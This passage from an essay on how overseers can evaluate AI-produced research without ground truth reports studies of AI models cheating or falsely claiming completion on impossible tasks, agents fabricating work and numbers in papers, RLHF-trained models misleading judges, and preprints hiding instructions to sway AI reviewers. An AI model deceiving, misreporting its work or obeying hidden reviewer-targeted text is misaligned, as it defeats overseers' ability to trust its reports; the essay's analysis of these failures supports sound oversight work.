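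The overseer will probably have to guess how hard a task is for the system, and people guess badly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of more than 4,000 language models on six sets of test questions to estimate how hard each question was for the models, then compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length on one set of mathematics problems. Most of the others were weak, and some were negative. A task that looks to the overseer only slightly harder than those in the system's record may be much harder for the system.

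The record should also include impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. A record of only solvable problems would not reveal this behaviour, even though a system working at the limit of its ability will often meet problems it cannot solve.

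### How little a clean record rules out

Some failures are rare but serious, such as a system hiding a flaw in its results. Suppose that a system completes $n$ independent tasks without such a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a record this clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

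The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean tasks, the overseer can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and after 1,000, rates above 0.3%. To rule out a rate of one in a million, she would need about three million clean tasks. A single failure in n tasks raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

A system that sabotages one task in 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without sabotaging any. A record of 100 clean tasks is therefore only 1.1 times as likely to come from a system that never sabotages its work as it would be from this one. With 3,000 clean tasks, this likelihood ratio rises to about 20.

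These figures hold only if the tasks are independent. If the tester made 1,000 tasks by rewording ten problems a hundred times each, the system may in effect have passed only ten tests, and the bound would be 26% instead of 0.3%. The tester must also notice every failure. If she catches only half, the bound doubles. Finally, the system must behave in later work as it did in the test, and it might not if it can recognise tests.

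### From the proxy to the true task

A much longer record would make luck an unlikely explanation for a system's success, but the questions would still differ from the work itself. Bowkis and colleagues call the work that the overseer cares about the "true task" and a related task that people can grade a "proxy". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that predicts these results well may have learned what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, it may have learned only how models behave in those tests.

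To test directly whether a system's skill on questions with known answers carries over to the true task, someone has to grade its work on that task. If anyone could do so reliably, the overseer would hardly need the known-answer questions as a proxy.

Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the system's skill carries over. If it does, the system will be right as often as in its record, and if not, it will be right 30% of the time. For a system with a record of 95%, her overall confidence in an answer should be

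$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.30 \approx 0.76$$

Even a perfect record, however many tasks it contained, would raise this only to 0.79. To be more confident, she needs evidence about the 70%.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to get evidence on whether a good record on questions with known answers carries over to the task experts cannot check. Researchers could learn enough about how AI systems generalise to predict when a skill will carry over, or they could improve oversight until people can grade the true task. For now, the main evidence comes from experiments on pairs of tasks that researchers can already grade. Most of these experiments measure whether training on one task improves performance on another, which is related to, but different from, the overseer's question of whether a good record on one task predicts a good record on the other.

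Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, began one line of this work in 2023 with the weak-teacher set-up that Anthropic later gave its agents to improve. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model consistently did better than its teacher, though it could have learned to copy the mistakes. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to do language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between them. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

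The results were much worse on reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot replies people will prefer. Of the tasks tested, this was the closest to how companies train chatbots to behave well.

Burns and colleagues think the weak teacher only needs to draw out knowledge the strong model already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical work had not settled whether ordinary training can be proved to do this in realistic settings while preserving the model's other abilities. If Burns and colleagues are right, success on one task is weak evidence about a task where the model lacks such knowledge.

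Burns and colleagues also point out two ways in which their experiment may have been easier than supervising a superhuman system, so its results are probably too optimistic. Their strong models probably had not learned to imitate weak models, whereas a future system will have learned a great deal about how people behave, and human mistakes may be easy for it to copy. The strong models had also been trained on text by people who were good at similar tasks, which may have made the ability easy to draw out. No such text will exist for superhuman work.

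Work that an overseer cannot check may also be unfamiliar to her. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) argues that unfamiliar data makes weak supervision even less effective. It proposes training the strong model with several weak teachers and continually adjusting the weight given to each. Presumably this helps only if at least one teacher can handle the new data.

Two 2024 studies, by Hase and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, had encouraging results on moving from easy tasks to hard ones. Hase and colleagues found that training a model on easy questions prepared it for hard ones almost as well as training it on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues dispute this. They sorted each of their six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and with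 a large enough gap the training sometimes made a model worse. On one broad set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on other easy questions but had lost most of the benefit by the middle of the difficulty scale. Training on the hardest questions often failed to improve performance on easy ones or made it worse, so an overseer cannot assume that a system with an impressive record on hard problems is reliable on simple ones.

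Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more transfer because they compared only two or three levels of difficulty and relied on human ratings, which group together questions that are easy and hard for models. The training method may also matter, since Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. None of their models had more than 14 billion parameters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training models on 802 simpler instances of its tasks, such as short planning problems. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on harder instances too, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. Both studies therefore suggest that supervised fine-tuning transfers poorly from easy to hard questions, though other methods may do better.

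The 2026 study also tested transfer to problems that used the same procedure but appeared in a different form. The benefit was close to zero or negative. This is worrying for anyone relying on a proxy, because the true task usually differs from the proxy in form as well as in difficulty.

There is the least evidence on the most important question, which is whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Some people in the industry expect that training on more checkable tasks will produce general good judgement, and today's models already write well, which is a fuzzy skill. Bowkis and colleagues do not find this persuasive. People can judge writing reliably and developers could train on their feedback directly, so good writing is not evidence that skill carries over to tasks where such feedback is misleading.

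### Go programs that beat everyone except their attackers

In the board game Go, where everyone can see who won, a program's superb record may not carry over to a new kind of opponent. KataGo is a program that plays far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

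The attacker is a bad Go player, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo rates as safe until it is too late to save. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Letting KataGo search more positions helped only somewhat, and at 10 million positions per move it still lost 72% of its games to the attacker.

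In one match, the attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. An observer who had seen that version win 1,000 games in a row against ordinary opponents would have calculated that it loses less than 0.3% of the time, a figure that would have been correct only for ordinary opponents.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already made the first by adding examples of the weak positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against it. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each of the three programs.

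| Repair | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak positions added to training | None to the original attacker | Up to 92%; a later version lost 56% when searching 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | Up to 90%; 42% when searching 65,536 positions per move |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% when searching 512 positions per move | 78% when searching 65,536 positions per move |

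All three repairs look successful when judged by the middle column. The new attackers mostly used variants of the same ring trick, which people find no harder to defend against than the original. The repairs did make attacks harder. For example, one new attacker won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Still, training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

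One new attack, unrelated to rings, exploited a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker got KataGo to give away two stones, which the rule then prevented it from winning back. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about this research, KataGo's developer estimates that which version of the rule is used makes no difference in at least 99.9% of positions. The arrangement of stones that the attacker used is also usually harmless. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training included few games in which the rule mattered for that arrangement.

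A weakness can survive millions of games if it rarely matters in ordinary play. Suppose it decides one ordinary game in 100,000. The program then has a 99% chance of playing 1,000 ordinary games without the weakness affecting a result, but an opponent who knows about it can exploit it in almost every game.

Later results are harder to assess. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the older kind of network with transformer components that take in the whole board better. Over 720 games from openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat their program 24% of the time and beat a conventional network they had trained in the same way 70% of the time. But they did not train a new attacker, so their result belongs in the middle column of the table, where the other repairs also looked good.

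KataGo switched to transformer models in August 2026, and its developers describe them as stronger than all earlier models. The ratings are based on more than two million games, but the developers warn on KataGo's website that the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. The website reports no games against attackers trained on the new models. Tseng and colleagues had not ruled out that a much deeper transformer would fix the vulnerability. The new models may therefore be safer, but their ratings are not evidence that they are.

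KataGo's win rate is still a good reason to take its advice in an ordinary game, but it is a poor guide when something is searching for the cases in which KataGo fails. In AI research, such a search doesn't require a hostile person, because training a system to win reviewers' approval is also a search for cases that the reviewers misjudge.

An overseer can run her own search by paying a separate team to look for tasks on which the system fails and recording how much effort the team spends before finding one. If the team finds none, she has evidence that the system lacks the weaknesses such a team could have found with that budget. Attacking a system's alignment research would still be harder than attacking KataGo, because the rules of Go determine who won, while the team would need some way to tell that the research's conclusions were wrong.

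## Expert opinion, peer review, citations and adoption

An overseer who cannot test a result, and has no relevant track record for the system that produced it, can still find out what specialists think of it. They may have reviewed the work, cited it or begun to use it. These indicators are the closest equivalents of the praise, copying and commercial success that patent courts consider. They are easier to study than the courts' evidence, because a conference can send the same paper to two sets of reviewers and compare the verdicts.

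### Two committees, one set of papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested how often two groups of reviewers disagree about the same papers. In 2014 the programme chairs picked about 170 of 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers at random into two groups and had both groups review each paper (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The groups disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, they disagreed on 23.0% (Beygelzimer et al., 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

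A disagreement rate of 23% sounds low, but most of the agreement was about which papers to reject. The acceptance rate was only 22.7%, and two committees choosing that share of papers at random would disagree about 35% of the time. If each committee accepted 22.7%, their decisions on 1,000 papers would look roughly like this:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
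| First committee accepts | 112 | 115 |
| First committee rejects | 115 | 658 |

A paper that the first committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the second, compared with 15% for a paper that the first rejected. Acceptance is therefore evidence of what other reviewers would think, but a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Agreement between committees does not show that either is right. As a rough check, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 review scores with the citations the papers had received seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly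 high scores and a correlation is harder to see in a narrow range.

Citations are a doubtful standard. Demes (2026), in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, a post for an open catalogue of research, points out that they take years to accumulate, favour work that is already well cited, and reflect a paper's use more than its novelty. They are worse as evidence that a finding is true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, compared papers that large projects in psychology, economics and general science had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. In that sample, a high citation count was, if anything, a reason to doubt the result. One possible explanation is that surprising findings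 attract more citations and are also more likely to be false.

### AI-written papers before human reviewers

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built a system called the AI Scientist, which thinks of research ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report sending three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were judging came from an AI system, but not which ones. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the acceptance line, while the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand.

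The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If the three papers had been typical workshop submissions, about two would have been accepted, and the chance of at least one acceptance would have been 97%. One acceptance out of three is therefore a milestone for automation but weak evidence of quality. Sakana's own researchers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

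People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the ideas suited the workshop, the code did what the paper described and the formatting was right. The success rate across everything the system produced would presumably have been lower. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, 2025), an outside test, found several critical shortcomings, including in how the AI Scientist reviewed earlier literature.

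Selection can mislead more when nobody reports it. Producing a paper now costs a developer little, so it can submit many, announce the acceptances and not mention the rejections. A paper rejected by one NeurIPS committee had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submits ten papers that each have that chance, and the decisions are independent, it has an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. An overseer who hears that a system's paper passed peer review should ask how many papers the developer submitted.

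She should also ask who did the work that the reviewers liked. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped produce a paper accepted for a main talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. People thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript before submission, and they present the paper as their own work, with the system as a tool. The acceptance is therefore evidence about the people and the system together, which is the nexus problem again.

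### Reviewers who had already worked on the question

Ordinary reviewers have a few hours and may know little about the exact problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter test called a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to grade the result as they would a conference submission.

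They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a neural network for tables no longer resembles the data it was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including an extension, with $3,000 for the model and further credit for experiments. The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the second 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

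The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast on this point had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and never started over. One agent tested a few signals from inside the network, found that they did not work and argued that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

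Cong Lu, who helped to create Sakana's AI Scientist, told *Nature* that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive harness, the software that directs a model's work, would easily have fixed some of these faults. His reply appears in Huxiu's Chinese translation of the news story, *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). A reader commenting on the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, similarly argued that the test measures the model and its harness together. Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated the objection and repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. Most of the faults recurred, though this agent did find realistic data to work with. A quirk of the first harness therefore probably doesn't explain the faults, but Lu's suggestion remains open until someone tries a harness like Sakana's on the same questions.

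The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to defend, which could have biased their scores. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found that 6,749 scientists rating AI-generated research ideas favoured those resembling their own. In the shadow evaluation, this bias could have raised or lowered the scores, since the agents began close to the authors' ideas and ended far from them. Some core members of Kapoor's team are also known sceptics about rapid AI progress, which they disclose. But some faults, such as breaking a page limit or drawing a sweeping conclusion from a handful of tests, are not matters of taste. The scores are a fair verdict on the two papers, but the sample is too small to show what such agents can do in general.

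*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) made this kind of grading depend less on a reviewer's overall impression. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished follow-up to an existing paper, along with conditions that any satisfactory version had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Such misreporting is not inevitable, since Kirgis and colleagues found none in their agents' final papers, but a reviewer has little chance of noticing it without reading the agent's records as well as the paper.

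### AI reviewers

Specialists cannot read everything that AI systems write, so developers have started to use AI systems as reviewers. Yamada and colleagues built one, the Automated Reviewer, and report that it predicts conference decisions about as well as people do. On papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers at NeurIPS. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. These two shares are very different for the Automated Reviewer and for human reviewers.

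| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers that they accept | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers that they accept | 17% | 52% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The ratios concern acceptance by the conference (or, for the human reviewers, by a second committee), not the paper's quality. The samples are also small, so the AI's figures could be off by several points. Still, the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected. An overseer learns less from its approval than she would from a human reviewer's, and more from its rejection.

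The AI reviews in the shadow evaluation fit this pattern only in part. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later named. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The test included no good paper to distinguish the tool from such a reviewer. A more lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation". An agent that can consult several reviewers can choose to report the most favorable review, so the overseer, not the agent, should choose the reviewer and should insist on seeing every review.

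AI systems have improved much faster at the narrower job of finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors AI checkers catch in papers that evaluate public policies. On test papers with a single error each, the share of errors caught by the best models rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. That is a strong reason to run such a checker on any AI-written paper of this kind. But an overseer also needs to know how often the checker flags sound papers. If it flagged half of them, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 2. The absence of a flag would be far more informative, at least about the types of error in the benchmark.

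### AI judges of novelty

Judging whether an idea is new seems to be harder for AI systems than finding errors. In October 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study of the judges that developers use to rate the novelty of AI-generated research ideas. The researchers took highly rated papers from ICLR 2026 whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired these with poorly rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed, or with ideas that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had produced in a single attempt. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged which idea in each pair was more novel, or whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference.

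Small changes in the question had large effects. In one version, Sternlicht and colleagues told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Without that sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with an AI-generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right, whether or not the ideas were labelled correctly, so the second figure matters more than the accuracy.

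The labels are less certain, because Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the AI-generated ideas were less novel than the praised human ones. They had one computer science professor check 30 pairs, mostly ones that their strongest judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time, which makes a systematic mistake in the labels unlikely.

The obvious remedies did little. More reasoning changed accuracy by at most seven points, and some judges did better with less. Giving judges related papers helped some models but not others. One judge correctly rated an idea as novel because it combined two concepts, but after it was given a paper on each concept, it rejected the idea as a combination of existing concepts. Two specialised novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt, which cost up to 32 times less.

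When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt alone moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. This undermines a common kind of evidence for progress, because a developer could try several prompts, report the most flattering result and claim a large gain in originality without changing the system. AI judges may also overrate AI-written ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that AI judges consistently gave AI-written research questions high marks for novelty, while human experts rated the same questions lower. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark where experts had scored ideas from 1 to 5, AI judges mostly answered 3 or 4 and rarely recognised the ideas at either extreme.

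Novelty checks are more accurate when they ask a narrower question. Instead of judging a whole proposal at once, the checker built by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* splits it into claims and compares each with earlier papers. To test the checker without relying on anyone's opinion of novelty, they reworded published papers to look like new proposals, and generated other ideas that were missing from the earlier literature but that researchers later published. The checker caught 367 of 380 disguised copies and wrongly rejected 1.5% of the 400 later-published ideas, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 64. Existing checks that caught many copies also rejected many of the novel ideas. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the original of each disguised paper was always among the 20 or fewer papers the checker had to search,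 whereas in real use it must first find that paper in the whole literature.

Novelty matters to an overseer mainly when a developer offers an original discovery as proof of what the system can do. A named earlier paper is then far more useful to her than a novelty score, because she can ask a specialist to compare the paper with the discovery.

### Praise that authors can manufacture

Authors can raise all these indicators without improving the work. The mildest way is to choose words that score well. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,245 journal articles submitted to a British national assessment of research. ChatGPT gave higher average scores to abstracts that explicitly claimed novelty, and in 30 of 34 subject areas the gap was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. The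 wording may not have caused the higher scores, since novel papers may make such claims more often. Adding a novelty claim to an abstract and scoring it again would test whether it did.

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints that used white or tiny text to hide instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that such hidden text inflates AI reviewers' ratings. It estimated by simulation that manipulating 5% of reviews could push 12% of the papers ranked in the top 30% out of that group, so honest authors could lose places too. This trick is the easiest to stop because a conference can remove hidden text before review.

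Fabrication is harder to stop. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system could impress AI reviewers through presentation alone, with papers about experiments that nobody had run. The reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers written with the most successful approach. Even if they accepted every sound paper, they would be only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a sound paper as a fabricated one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.82). The reviewers often noted signs of fabrication and still gave scores high enough for acceptance. An overseer who uses AI reviewers should therefore read their comments and treat a suspicion of fabrication as a reason to stop, whatever the score.

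Citations can be bought. For *Google Scholar Is Manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scientist, posted AI-generated papers under that name and bought 50 citations for $300. Citations from people who tested the result would be harder to buy, but someone has to read the citing papers to count them.

All these tricks need a dishonest author, but training a model on human approval can mislead people without one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the model was no better at the tasks.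 The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 for the programming problems. The model had learned, for example, to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

The models in that experiment were small by present standards and the judges were short of time, but later work suggests that more careful auditing may not be enough. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others. An overseer who sampled 100 conversations at random would see about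 two with vulnerable users, and might well attribute any odd behaviour in them to chance.

### When other researchers adopt a method

Using a method takes more time and effort than praising it, and a researcher who switches to a new training technique will usually give it up if her results get worse. Adoption therefore resembles a series of small tests by people who want the method to work for their own purposes. It can be good evidence that the method works when those people would notice a failure.

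Wide adoption often supports a narrower claim than the one the inventors made. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network during training, and explained that it worked by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. Researchers widely adopted it because their networks trained faster. Three years later Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues found in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* that this stability had little to do with the benefit. Users were right that the method worked, but their success was almost no evidence for the original explanation. In alignment research, an overseer may need to know why a method works to judge whether it will still work on a more capable model.

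Adoption can also reflect what people find pleasant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Before the release, users in trials had liked the new version, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' preference and later called that the wrong decision. Users could reliably judge whether they enjoyed the conversation, but they were badly placed to notice that the model was agreeing with them too much.

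Fashion and marketing also raise adoption. When a famous laboratory recommends a method, or a popular software library turns it on by default, people may use it without having chosen it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published modifications to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, in one shared setting. Most brought no meaningful gain. Many of those that did help were small changes or came from the same code base the team used for its tests. Publication and a good reported score were not enough to show that a modification would work when other people used it.

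The overseer can ask how adopters chose the method, to learn whether they picked it because it is useful or because it is fashionable. Adoption is evidence when a team compared the method with a well-tuned alternative on its own problem. It provides almost no evidence when the team accepted a default setting or the adopters are the developer's own staff. As AI systems write more of a field's code, she should also check whether people or AI systems chose the method, because a system that tends to pick its own techniques could make them look popular by using them in hundreds of projects.

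She also needs to know who tried the method and gave it up, because such people rarely publish anything. Suppose that a team keeps a good method after 80% of trials and a useless one after 20%, and that the trials are independent. If five teams tried the method and all five kept it, the likelihood ratio is $4^5$, or about 1,000 in its favour. If 20 teams tried it and the same five kept it, the ratio is

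$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{5}\times\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{15} = 4^{-10}$$

which is about a million to one against. An observer who counted only current users would see five satisfied teams in both cases. Real trials are less independent than this, and a method may suit some problems and not others, but the overseer can get much of the missing information by asking a few specialists whether they have tried the method and what happened.

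Even a full list of trials helps little when users cannot detect failures. A method meant to stop a model from deceiving people could spread because it is cheap and leaves the model's other abilities intact. Its popularity is evidence that it works only if some users tried it on a model they knew to be deceptive and found that the deception stopped.

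## Agreement, consistency and independent rediscovery

An overseer who cannot detect failures directly can still compare verdicts. She can see whether several assessors agree, look for contradictions in one system's answers, or find out whether a second team has reached the same result. None of these checks requires ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the judgement she is testing.

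### How many opinions ten judges are worth

Suppose that several judges each estimate the probability that a safety measure will work. If their errors are independent, the estimates that are too high tend to cancel the ones that are too low, and the average of ten estimates has a tenth of the variance of a single one. Errors that the judges share do not cancel. If each of $n$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of their average estimate is

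$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the judges' individual errors and the second from what each pair has in common. Fully independent judges would achieve the same variance with a smaller number of opinions, the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten judges with an average correlation of $r = 0.5$ count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more such judges would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here.

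| Average correlation | 3 judges count as | 10 judges count as | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Even these figures can be too generous. A correlation measures how errors vary around their average, so it misses a bias that is the same on every question. If all ten judges rate every safety measure 20 points too high, their average will also be 20 points too high, whatever the value of $r$.

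Yes-or-no verdicts behave similarly. In the earlier example of two review panels, approval from a second, fully independent panel raised the chance that a result was good from 67% to 94%. If the panels' verdicts instead have a correlation of 0.5 both among good results and among bad ones, the second panel approves 55% of the bad results that the first approved. Approval from both panels then raises the chance to only 77%.

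### Mistakes that language models share

Language models' errors can be very highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. Three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, at which three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5. The comparison is rough because the correlation also depends on the questions. For example, an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

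Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, since the right answer is fixed in advance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have produced a correct majority about 95% of the time.

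The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is too weak to support its inference that the models collectively know the answer. If the questions had four options each, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of them.

Choosing better reviewers may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Accurate models did this substantially more often, as did models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Some of the convergence among accurate models may be harmless, since better models will tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right. Still, an overseer who recruits the three most accurate models should not assume that their judgments are independent.

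AI judges also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because capable judges resemble capable models, which deserve high scores. But the paper still found a link after controlling for accuracy, even for the best judges. A developer who uses one model to write research and a similar model to review it therefore risks inflated scores as well as shared mistakes.

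The overseer can measure how much her judges' errors overlap by giving them work she already knows is bad and counting how often they approve the same pieces. If two judges each approve 10% of this work and their errors are independent, they should both approve the same piece about 1% of the time. If that figure is close to 10%, the second judge catches almost none of the bad work that the first misses.

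### Ten papers and one assumption

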